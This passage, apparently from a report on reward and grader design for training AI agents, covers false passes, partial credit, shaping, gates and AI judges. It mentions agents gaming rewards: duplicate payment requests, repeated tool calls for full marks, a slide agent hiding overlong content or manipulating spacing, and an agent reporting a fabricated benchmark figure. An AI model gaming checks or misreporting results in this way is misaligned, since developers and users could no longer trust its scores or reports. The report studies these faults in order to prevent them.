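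Both graders were good at checking the requested work. They rejected 252 of 261 attempts with a step removed or a wrong value, and the other nine changes were harmless because the form's default value was already correct. Abrich chose the changes after reading the graders' code, so these numbers don't show how common each fault is.

Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task, and their reward formulas would give the duplicate request full marks. In 29 of 249 older test runs that created a payment request, the agent issued the same request twice on its own, although all 29 runs failed anyway.

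### Good work that fails

Some checks stop working after they are written. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because they used live websites whose layouts, addresses or functions had changed. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. OSWorld 2.0 avoids the problem by running its own copies of websites.

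Abrich cites an audit of 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks, including OSWorld and WorkArena, in which 15.3 percent of the grader's verdicts were judged wrong.

Developers can easily blame the agent for a false fail. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults that a team found in its own graders while building a set of tasks about reviving old software. Of these, 24 were false fails and two were false passes. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model. Some checks required more accuracy than anyone could reach by following the instructions. Before setting a threshold, the team now solves every case exactly as the instructions describe and measures the accuracy of the result.

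A stricter grader can fail correct work, so when two graders disagree, someone has to inspect the work itself. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 apparent false passes, programs that had earned a reward in training but then failed a larger set of tests. As the researchers refined their rules for classifying the programs, the share they could confirm as wrong fell from 69 percent to 48 percent. In the remaining cases, the fault lay elsewhere, for example in extra tests that rejected correct code or fed it invalid data.

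### Auditing a task in both directions

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes an audit of every task for both kinds of error. First, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules. Then two people independently completed the task to check that it was possible and that the grader accepted an honest solution. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, and the developers studied what they did. The developers revised or dropped any task that had a problem.

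The audit for false passes looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, a task might be to find the shortest walking route between several places. A check that covers only the stops would also accept a driving route. The audit for false fails looked for correct work that lost points over harmless details such as formatting. When the developers could describe the range of acceptable results, they loosened the check. Otherwise, they made the instructions more precise or removed the task.

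Shi and colleagues argue that some grading faults remain in OSWorld 2.0. In one task, the agent must find an approval letter among decoys in the user's email and compile a checklist from ten files. OSWorld 2.0 usually relies on checkpoints, but the grader for this task compares the result with a single reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1. In another task, the agent must schedule a meeting, and a small difference in timing or format scores 0, the same as not attempting the task.

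The scheduling task sounds like a false fail if the request really allowed the difference. The checklist result is less conclusive, because a strong model can make a mistake that a weaker one avoids, and Shi and colleagues don't show that the strong model's checklist was acceptable. They do show that an all-or-nothing score does little to help a developer find out whether it was.

A developer can test a grader before any agent has attempted the task by deliberately corrupting good results. This takes less work than having people redo the task. For the invoice, the developer would start with a correct final state, make one change at a time and run the grader on each version.

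| Change to a correct final state | Verdict the grader should give |
|---|---|
| The amount is 14,200 dollars | Fail |
| The attached PDF belongs to another invoice | Fail |
| A second copy of the record exists | Fail |
| The supplier's bank details are different | Fail |
| The due date is the same but in another format | Pass |
| The comments contain a harmless remark | Pass |

The last two rows test for false fails. Without them, a grader that rejects everything except an exact copy of the reference could pass the other rows.

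*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports good results from calibrating graders this way. In an audit of 100 tasks with new corruptions, the graders accepted three of 800 bad results and rejected six of 400 good ones. All six wrongly rejected results involved the same three-dimensional surface divided into a different mesh. However, the audit's bad results were artificial too, and agents may make mistakes that nobody thought to imitate.

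### Letting agents write the checks

This work has to be repeated for every new task, so developers would like AI agents to do it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why simply asking a coding agent to write a grader works poorly. The agent explores the software before any attempt has been made, but the grader will see only the state left afterward. Some requirements appear in company policy and not in the request. The agent also has no attempts yet on which to test the grader.

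Their system, Veritas, gives the coding agent a list of the evidence that the grader will have, a searchable library of 19,603 professional rules, and nine principles for writing checks. To measure the results, Zhang and colleagues compared the new graders' verdicts with those of existing graders that they had tested first. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

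In the invoice example, the flawed grader agreed with the truth on 97 percent of attempts. But it passed 4 percent of attempts and only 1 percent were right, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95.1 percent. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Veritas scored 0.79 on a newer version of tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored only 0.47, and its graders accepted 45 percent of the reference solutions. The graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine principles, the coding agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts, and its score on the customer-service tasks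 fell to 0.25.

Scale's generated graders had the opposite fault. They accepted every reference answer but also let errors through. The difference is probably because Scale had tested its graders against a reference solution, while the agents in Veritas never saw one. That test exposes graders that are too strict, but not ones that are too lenient.

### Keeping the solver and the grader apart

An agent that writes both the reference solution and the grader may just test whether other agents did the task its way. Suppose its script for the invoice task adds the comment "March cleaning". If its grader checks for that comment, every agent that leaves the comments empty will fail, although the request never mentioned comments.

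*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI agents, a generator and a discriminator. The generator sets up a starting state on one virtual computer and a finished version on another. The discriminator writes the grader. It knows the task and can inspect the resulting state of both computers, but it is blocked from reading the generator's scripts or opening its working folder.

A third agent runs the process and accepts a task only when five conditions hold:

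1. The script for the starting state runs without an error.
2. The script for the finished state runs without an error.
3. The grader gives the finished state a 1.
4. The grader gives the starting state a 0.
5. The grader contains none of several forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists.

If a condition fails, the discriminator reports what went wrong and the generator tries again, for up to five rounds. Several language models then vote on whether each surviving task is clear and fair. Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task several times, and both the new grader and an AI judge, which looks at the final screen, score the attempts. If the two scores differ too much, the task goes back for repair. Voting removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts another 1,278, or roughly 12 percent of those that had met all five conditions.

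This left 32,112 tasks according to the paper, or 32,122 according to the project's web page, *CUA-Gym*. They run in 110 environments, made up of 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications.

Wang and colleagues trained two models on 10,858 of the tasks, using a method that compares scores within a group as GRPO does.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B on OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
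| Qwen3.5-397B on OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B on WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B on WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of OSWorld, and the WebArena sites were not among the training applications. The models first learned to imitate successful attempts by Claude, but this can't explain the smaller model's gain on OSWorld-Verified, because that model scored only about 53 percent there after the imitation stage. When the team compared training sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, larger sets led to higher peak scores. The team did each of the largest training runs only once, so some of the improvement could be luck.

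These gains show that automatically written graders can be good enough to learn from, but not that they would pass Scale's test. Conditions 3 and 4 cover only an untouched state and a finished one, so a grader can satisfy both and still miss a wrong number in a state between the two. The trial attempts may expose some of these faults, but only if Claude happens to make the relevant mistake and the AI judge spots it on the screen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks may still be too loose. Their graders also check only the final state, not how the agent reached it.

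### What a reliable task costs

At the usual price of 200 to 2,000 dollars per task, buying as many tasks as CUA-Gym contains would cost 6.4 to 64 million dollars. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that 20,000 dollars for one task is rare but possible. The software costs extra. A simple replica of a website costs around 20,000 dollars, and one interviewee mentioned about 300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

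Training an agent on a task can cost more than the task itself. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task, and a bad grader can waste all of it. One attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task by Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $76, so testing a task with four trial attempts costs roughly $300. The tests pay for themselves if they reveal a fault that would have wasted the $2,400 in at least one task out of eight. This calculation leaves out the harm done by an agent that has learned a bad habit.

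Total spending is harder to estimate. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in a year. Wing VC, an investment firm, puts the company's spending at only tens of millions a year in its undated *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, but expects rapid growth. The newest figure covers more than environments and includes no separate estimate for them. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes reported in November that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data-labelling firms.

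Money alone doesn't produce good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. Another said their company could sell more tasks if it could make more that were good enough. Graders rarely work the first time and need many rounds of testing. Buyers also have to make sure the experts they're paying aren't secretly using a language model to write the tasks.

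## Partial credit for unfinished work

On long tasks, a grader that accepts only a perfect final state gives a half-trained agent very little to learn from. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the task. It completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰) but a 100-step task only 0.6 percent of the time. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail provides no learning signal, so the share of useful groups falls as tasks get longer.

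| Steps in the task | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 72% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.06% |

At a success rate of 1 percent, developers waste about 17 in every 20 groups of attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 tool calls per task in *OSWORLD 2.0*. At that length, an agent with 95 percent reliability per call would finish about one task in 12 million. Real agents do far better because they make fewer mistakes and can correct some of them. Small improvements in reliability also make a large difference. Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent per step would raise the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps from about 0.6 percent to 37 percent.

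Developers can filter out the failed groups, as Xiaomi did. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *VH-GPO* that this requires extra attempts and doesn't show the agent how to do the tasks it always fails.

The usual alternative is partial credit, which rewards an attempt for meeting some of the requirements. Each requirement that earns credit is called a checkpoint, and its weight is its share of the reward.

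### Seven eighths of an invoice

Each of the eight requirements for the 12,400-dollar invoice could be worth one eighth of the score. An invoice with a single error would then score 7/8, whether the error is an amount of 14,200 dollars, a missing manager's approval or the wrong supplier. An agent that does nothing would score 1/8, because the database already meets the requirement that it contain no duplicate. The firm would much rather have no record than one that may send its money to the wrong company, but the record with the wrong supplier would score higher.

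Here is how GRPO would treat four failed attempts under equal weights.

| Attempt | Faults | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No approval | 0.875 | +1 |
| 2 | No approval | 0.875 | +1 |
| 3 | No approval, no PDF | 0.75 | −1 |
| 4 | No PDF, wrong due date | 0.75 | −1 |

With an all-or-nothing reward, all four attempts would score zero and training would not change the agent. With partial credit, the agent learns to attach the PDF, but training also discourages the fourth attempt, the only one in which the agent asked the manager. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the gap of one eighth has as much effect here as the gap between two complete successes and two complete failures.

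Training can stall again once every attempt in a group enters the invoice perfectly but skips the manager. All of them then score 7/8, which is as uninformative as all of them scoring 0.

A developer could give the important requirements more weight. Suppose the weights add up to 1, the supplier, the amount and the approval each have weight *w*, and any attempt that gets all three right should outscore any attempt that gets one of them wrong. An attempt that gets only those three right scores 3*w*, and an attempt that gets everything right except one of them scores 1 − *w*. So *w* has to be more than a quarter, which leaves less than a quarter for the other five requirements to share.

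This becomes harder as tasks grow. If ten essential requirements have equal weight, each needs only slightly more than 1/11 of the total to satisfy the same rule, and an attempt that gets one of them wrong can still score almost 0.91. The graders that detected the corrupted number in Scale AI's corruption test had the same weakness.

Even choosing the checkpoints takes some thought. Salesforce AI Research's *SCUBA*, a benchmark for agents that operate the company's customer-management software, includes a request to set up a queue called "enterprise client support" for customer cases, with Alice Bob and Sofia Bennett as members. The grader checks four values: the name, the type of record, the members and a blank email address. If these were four equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that created an otherwise wrong queue would earn a quarter of the reward for an email field it never touched.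 The developer would also have to decide how much to give an agent that added Alice but not Sofia.

### A reward for Jira and Confluence

Vissa, Mane and colleagues at the AI company Centific published a complete reward of this kind, including its point values and its faults, in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026). They built small imitations of Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking tasks, and Confluence, its program for a team's shared pages. They then trained two small Qwen models with GRPO. A program computed the reward from the list of the agent's tool calls.

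The most complex tasks require the agent to use both Jira and Confluence. For example, it must create the sub-task "Write Release Notes" under an existing Jira issue, assign it to a particular user, and create a Confluence page called "Release Notes 1.0" in the right place. The points are as follows.

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Gets the five details of the Jira sub-task right | 5 × 0.10 |
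| Gets the four details of the Confluence page right | 4 × 0.10 |
| In Jira, reads before writing, writes correctly and checks afterwards | 0.15 |
| In Confluence, does the same | 0.15 |
| Completes both halves | 0.15 |
| Never creates the sub-task, or never creates the page | −0.25 each |
| Sends data in an invalid form | −0.25 for each program |
| Creates a duplicate | −0.15 each |
| Calls a tool that does not exist | −0.15 each |
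| Makes more than six calls | −0.05 for each extra call |

The positive points add up to 1.35. The program subtracts the penalties and then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Because of that limit, some of the points have no effect on the score. In the successful attempt that Vissa and colleagues print, the agent reads the Jira issue and the parent page, then creates the sub-task and the new page. According to the table, it earns 0.90 for the details, 0.10 in each program for reading first and writing correctly, and 0.15 for completing both halves. The total of 1.25 is capped at 1. The agent never opens the new records to check them, but the points for doing so could not have raised its score.

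The surplus can also offset the penalty for a mistake. An agent that does everything, including the checks, makes six calls and earns 1.35. If it also creates a second copy of the sub-task, it loses 0.15 for the duplicate and 0.05 for the seventh call. That leaves 1.15, which the program reduces to 1, a perfect score.

The bonuses for good procedure count only if the agent leaves each program in a "valid state". This rule might prevent the problem, but Vissa and colleagues don't specify whether a duplicate makes the state invalid. If it does, the attempt also loses the 0.15 for its procedure in Jira and the 0.15 for completing both halves, and its score is 0.85.

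A developer could avoid the doubt by capping the positive points at 1 before subtracting penalties, so that the attempt with a duplicate would score 0.80. The developer could instead divide the total by 1.35. The duplicate then lowers the score by about 0.15, and the successful attempt that skipped the checks scores 0.93, so the agent can still raise its score by checking.

The lower limit also hides differences between attempts. In an early attempt, the agent read the issue and the parent page and then stopped. It lost 0.50 for the two missing records, so it scored 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. If every attempt in a group stops at that point, partial credit gives GRPO no more training signal than an all-or-nothing reward would.

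In another early attempt, the agent created the page but repeatedly sent the sub-task's details in the wrong form, and it scored 0.52. Every value in the table is a multiple of 0.05, so the program must have applied a rule or value that isn't in the table.

The reward for a simpler task was much worse. The agent had to move a Jira ticket to the right status, as in "Please resolve ticket ISK1." It earned 0.25 for each tool call, up to a maximum of 1, and lost nothing for superfluous or invented calls, so any four calls earned full marks. In one attempt, the agent made nine calls to the tool that changes the status, worth 2.25 points before the limit, and scored 1. The smaller model also lost a bonus because it followed the tool's rules, which require the ticket's status code as text, while the reward compared it as a number.

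Vissa and colleagues disclose both faults and leave this task out of their claims. On the other four types of task, the average reward rose after training.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create both a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

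The gains are large, but each type has only 6 to 12 requests, and the researchers tested the model on the same requests it had trained on. The results show that GRPO can learn from such a reward, but not that the agent could handle a new request. Because the results are averages of the reward itself, they also would not reveal a duplicate that the limit had hidden. The one published example of a successful attempt has no duplicate, which is some reassurance.

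Getting even five rewards to work took repeated trial runs. Some rewards were too weak for the model to learn from, some had loopholes, and others let training stall once every attempt reached the same partial solution. Vissa and colleagues consider this trial and error the main obstacle to covering Atlassian's hundreds of other commands. They suggest generating most of the points automatically from each command's published description, which lists the required fields and their types. Someone would still have to choose the bonuses for good procedure.

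### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Partial credit is one form of shaping, and like the points in CoastRunners, it can easily reward the wrong thing. In an older example, researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out how to prevent this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developer first defines a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state according to how promising it is. At each step, the agent receives the change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

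bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. An agent gains potential when it moves forward and loses it when it moves back, so riding in circles earns nothing.

To see why the bonus cannot change which policy is best, add it up over an attempt that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on to *s*ₜ. The bonus at each step is discounted like any other reward:

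[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁), and the second subtracts the same amount. The second contributes γ²Φ(*s*₂), and the third subtracts that. Everything in the middle cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping, and only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the developer sets the potential to zero once the attempt has ended, the added rewards sum to −Φ(*s*₀). This sum depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

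Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states does not have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best.

For the invoice, the potential could be the share of the eight requirements currently met. It starts at 1/8 because the requirement that there be no duplicate is already met. The table uses γ = 1 and compares an agent that gets the approval with one that skips it.

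| Event | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a record with five correct details | +5/8 | +5/8 |
| Attaches the PDF | +1/8 | +1/8 |
| Gets the manager's approval | +1/8 | none |
| Stops, so the potential drops to zero | −8/8 | −7/8 |
| **Total bonus** | **−1/8** | **−1/8** |
| Reward for the complete task | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7/8** | **−1/8** |

The agent that skips the manager collects most of the bonuses and then loses them all. The two attempts differ by exactly 1, as they did without shaping.

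This doesn't help basic GRPO, which uses only each attempt's total. Four failed attempts would all score −1/8, and equal scores produce no learning. Leaving out the final drop would make the scores differ again, but the guarantee would no longer hold, because the total bonus would be Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀), which is ordinary partial credit minus a constant.

Potential-based shaping helps methods that judge each step partly by what happens soon after it, such as PPO, which uses a second model to estimate rewards. Saving a correct record earns an immediate +5/8, so the agent can learn that the step was good without first completing the whole task.

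The developer also has to run the checks after every step, and an attempt that runs out of time must lose its potential like any other. Otherwise an agent could score higher by stalling until time runs out than by stopping. Shaping doesn't fix flaws in the original task reward, so if the check for the amount also accepts "12400" in the comments, that loophole will remain.

### Gates and penalties

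Multiplication can keep partial credit from outweighing an essential requirement. A gate is a check that sets the whole reward to zero when it fails. For the invoice, the developer could make gates of the supplier, the amount, the absence of duplicates and the approval, and give partial credit for the other four requirements:

reward = supplier × amount × no duplicate × approval × (share of the other four met)

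| Attempt | All or nothing | Equal weights | Gates with partial credit | Potential-based total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Only the PDF is missing | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Only the approval is missing | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Only the amount is wrong | 0 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

In the earlier group of four failures, the three attempts without approval now score 0. The fourth attempt asked the manager but had no PDF and the wrong due date. It scores 0.5, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, so training now encourages asking the manager.

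But gates bring back some of the original problem. If the agent asks the manager in only one attempt out of a hundred, at least 85 percent of the groups of 16 contain only zeros, however well the agent fills in the dates. Each additional gate makes this worse, and if all eight requirements are gates, the reward is all-or-nothing again. Developers therefore have to limit gates to faults that would make the work harmful or useless.

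Some developers give credit for secondary qualities only when the main result is right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this with a search agent after a reward with several parts proved exploitable. Verma recommends adding partial credit when every reward is stuck at zero, and making the reward depend on correctness once the model starts to exploit it. The book mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the invoice example, such a rule could add a bonus for using few steps only if the record is correct. This would avoid rewarding fast wrong entries, but an inexperienced agent that never gets a record right would earn nothing.

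*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward meant to help beginner agents with programming and command-line work while limiting what they can gain by cheating. Before starting, the agent writes a plan divided into stages, such as finding a fault, repairing it and testing the repair. Afterwards, a language model assigns each step to a stage, and code or an AI judge determines whether each stage achieved its goal. Each step gets +1 or −1 for the outcome of the whole attempt, plus or minus a smaller amount for the outcome of its stage.

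| | Stage achieved its goal | Stage missed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Attempt failed | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |

The lowest score for a successful attempt is higher than the highest score for a failed one, so an agent can't make up for failing the task by doing well in the individual stages.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues penalize some tool calls but never give a positive reward for one, because an agent could then collect it by making more calls, as one did in the Jira ticket task. A language model helps judge the stages, and an agent could fool it with pointless steps. If a stage calls for repeated attempts at a repair, for example, the agent could just run the same test several times. Code therefore checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks, and reduces the reward for any such step to −1 unless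 it is already lower.

The stage rewards and penalties apply only when no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75 percent do. Otherwise, the outcomes vary enough to learn from, and each step gets +1 or −1 based only on whether the attempt succeeded. This limits the harm a badly chosen stage can do, though a group in which every attempt fails can still teach the agent to satisfy that stage.

The larger of the two models solved 77.3 percent of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, and across three benchmarks the two models improved on their starting scores by an average of about 10 points. That improvement includes whatever the models would have gained from outcome rewards alone, so it does not show how much the stages contributed. Office work would also need its own equivalent of the programmer's stages. "Find the supplier, enter the invoice, get the approval" would work for a simple invoice,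 but not for an expense claim that changes halfway through.

### Partial scores for testing, full success for training

WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent buys products to order, has one of the best-known partial-credit formulas. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), who built it, score each purchase by comparing it with the request:

score = *t* × (attributes matched + options matched + price) ÷ (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

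The price term is 1 if the product is within the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor *t* cuts the reward to a low value or zero when the agent buys an obviously different type of product that shares some features with the right one.

Suppose a customer asks for an adjustable office chair with lumbar support, in black, for less than 150 dollars. The request has two attributes, one option and a price limit. If the agent buys a blue chair that meets the other requirements, it scores (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75. It gets the same score for an otherwise suitable black chair that costs 400 dollars. The customer might keep the blue chair, but would surely return the expensive one.

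Yao and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human shoppers, then continued with reinforcement learning on this score. The average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the share of perfect purchases fell slightly, from 29.1 to 28.7 percent. That drop is two purchases out of 500 test requests, which could easily be chance.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gave a training reward of 10 for a perfect purchase and 0 for any other, and used the partial score only to report test results. This removes the incentive to settle for the blue chair, but it leaves a weak model with many groups in which every attempt scores 0.

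Li, Zhou and colleagues turn some of the failures in those groups into successes instead of giving partial credit. When every attempt in a group fails, a stronger teacher model takes over from a late point in one of them and tries to finish the task. If the teacher succeeds, the system looks for the earliest point on the teacher's route from which the weaker student model can finish on its own. The student then trains on the teacher's few corrective steps and its own successful ending.

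With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the success rate in WebShop rose from 71.6 percent under ordinary GRPO to 77.3 percent. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, it rose from 59.4 to 94.8 percent. With a larger student, the extra attempts added less than 3 percent to the text the student normally generated.

Like Salimans and Chen's method for Montezuma's Revenge, this method works only if the environment can restore earlier states exactly. It also needs a teacher that can do the task. When no existing model can finish the task, partial credit may be the only way to give attempts different scores.

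### How far partial scores run ahead of finished work

Partial credit is less risky in testing than in training, because a misleading test score does not change the agent's behavior. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses checkpoints to give partial credit because an all-or-nothing score gives zero both to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only a final check.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8 percent of the available credit but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same share of the credit, 49.5 and 48.9 percent, but GPT-5.5 completed only 14 of the 108 tasks, while Opus 4.7 completed about 20. No model in the analysis completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

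More reasoning sometimes raised a model's partial credit without raising the number of tasks it completed. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 41.5 percent of the credit, up from 33.9 percent at the medium setting, but completed nine tasks instead of ten. Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern on a newer leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0* kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. In one pair of runs, a higher reasoning setting raised its partial score from 68.9 to 73.1 percent but lowered its completion rate from 36.9 to 33.3 percent. A developer choosing between those settings would have to know whether partial credit or completion matters for the job.

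Both numbers have risen quickly. These are some of the highest results available in early December 2026, with the June result for comparison.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, another run | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
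| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's figures were reported by Vellum, an AI software company, which notes that the task files differ from those of earlier releases. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, says Anthropic also modified some tasks and their grading for the Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI doesn't explain on its leaderboard why Opus 5 has two such different results at the same setting. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for its model in *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev says these are partial scores on only some of the tasks. The rise in scores since June is much larger than the differences between runs, but those differences are too large for anyone to tell which of the leading models is best.

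Publishers of these results disagree on which number to put first. Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes.

An agent's full-credit rate and average score together also show how it does on the tasks it fails to complete. In June, Opus 4.8 earned full credit on 20.6 percent of the tasks and averaged 54.8 percent overall, so it must have averaged about 43 percent on the rest. By the same calculation, the best Opus 5 run averaged about 60 percent on the tasks it did not complete.

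The value of that 60 percent to an employer depends on what is missing or wrong. If an expense claim is obviously missing a receipt, a clerk can attach it in a minute. If one of thirty amounts is wrong, the clerk has to check all thirty to find it, which may take nearly as long as preparing the claim.

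## Rubrics and AI judges for work without one right answer

Suppose the manager refuses to approve the 12,400-dollar invoice because the cleaners missed a week, and asks the agent to tell the supplier by email. Code can check that the email went to the address on file and names the right invoice, but not whether it is tactful. A search for "please" would pass a rude email that contained the word, and requiring a match with a reference answer would fail nearly every good email, because people would word it differently.

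For a lot of office work, code can check only part of the result. It can recompute the totals in a financial memo, or count the slides in a deck and find empty boxes. It can't assess whether the memo's conclusion follows from the totals or whether an audience could follow the deck's argument.

Usually, an AI judge scores the work against a rubric. A rubric for the email might give two points for explaining the refusal accurately, two for a courteous tone and one for telling the supplier what to do next. The judge checks which criteria the email meets, and the reward is the share of points earned.

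Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, combined code and AI judges in a reward for slide decks. Half of the weight goes to things a program can measure, such as whether each slide has a title and displays properly. Another 30 percent goes to the look of the slides, which Claude Opus 4.6 scores. For the last 20 percent, a language model sees only the finished deck and guesses the brief, and a program compares the guess with the real one:

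recovery score = 0.40 × topic + 0.25 × audience + 0.15 × number of slides + 0.20 × themes

If the model correctly identifies everything except the audience, the deck scores 0.75. This is a clever test of whether a deck conveys its purpose, but an agent could also score well by printing the brief on the first slide.

The trained model, with 7 billion weights, reached 91.2 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's quality score. But Opus 4.6 also judged the slides' appearance, so part of its score came from its own judgments. A longer run of 1,000 training steps ended in mode collapse, in which a model produces much the same output whatever the task. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that an agent trained on slides hid overlong content by cutting it off, or manipulated the spacing. The developers responded by measuring each slide as it appears on screen.

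### How the Universal Verifier scores an attempt

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, scores a web agent's attempt in seven stages:

1. A language model writes the rubric from the request alone, before it sees the attempt.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. For each criterion, the system keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and a model notes what they show.
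4. The system drops criteria that turned out not to apply and corrects assumptions that the screenshots disprove.
5. A model scores each criterion using the screenshots and compares the result with an earlier score based only on the log of the agent's actions. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot counts.
6. A separate search looks for side effects.
7. A model decides whether the user got what they wanted, and another step lists what went wrong.

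The fifth stage can catch small fabricated details. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2 percent on a standard measure, but the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8 percent.

Matching screenshots to criteria keeps the judge from having to read dozens of images at once. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra images by giving a judge the one screenshot that settled the question, then adding others from the same attempt. The judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell from 68 to 61. Adding the same amount of meaningless imagery did not lower the score, so the drop apparently came from the other screenshots' content rather than the length of the input.

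Besides its yes-or-no outcome verdict, the verifier scores how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned ÷ points available

Both totals include only the criteria that apply. For example, one request was to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earned 10 of 13 points, losing three of the four points for the price. If there had been no direct flight, the price criterion would not have applied, and the score would have been 9 out of 9.

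The process score also separates avoidable failures from obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent loses points for choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one try, but not when a product is sold out or a login page requires a password it doesn't have.

Suppose an agent has to order printer toner from a web shop. The rubric gives 3 points for finding the right cartridge, 2 for choosing the right quantity and 3 for placing the order. The agent gets the first two right, but the shop then demands a login that nobody gave it, so it reports the problem and stops. It keeps the points for the order:

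process score = (3 + 2 + 3) ÷ (3 + 2 + 3) = 1

The outcome verdict is still a failure because the user has no toner. An agent that chose the wrong cartridge before reaching the same login page would score 5/8.

Both attempts get the same outcome verdict, but the careful one gets a higher process score. However, an agent that got around the login page by finding the same toner at another shop would also get a process score of 1, so training on the process score alone would not encourage it to look for another shop.

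### Faults in the rubric

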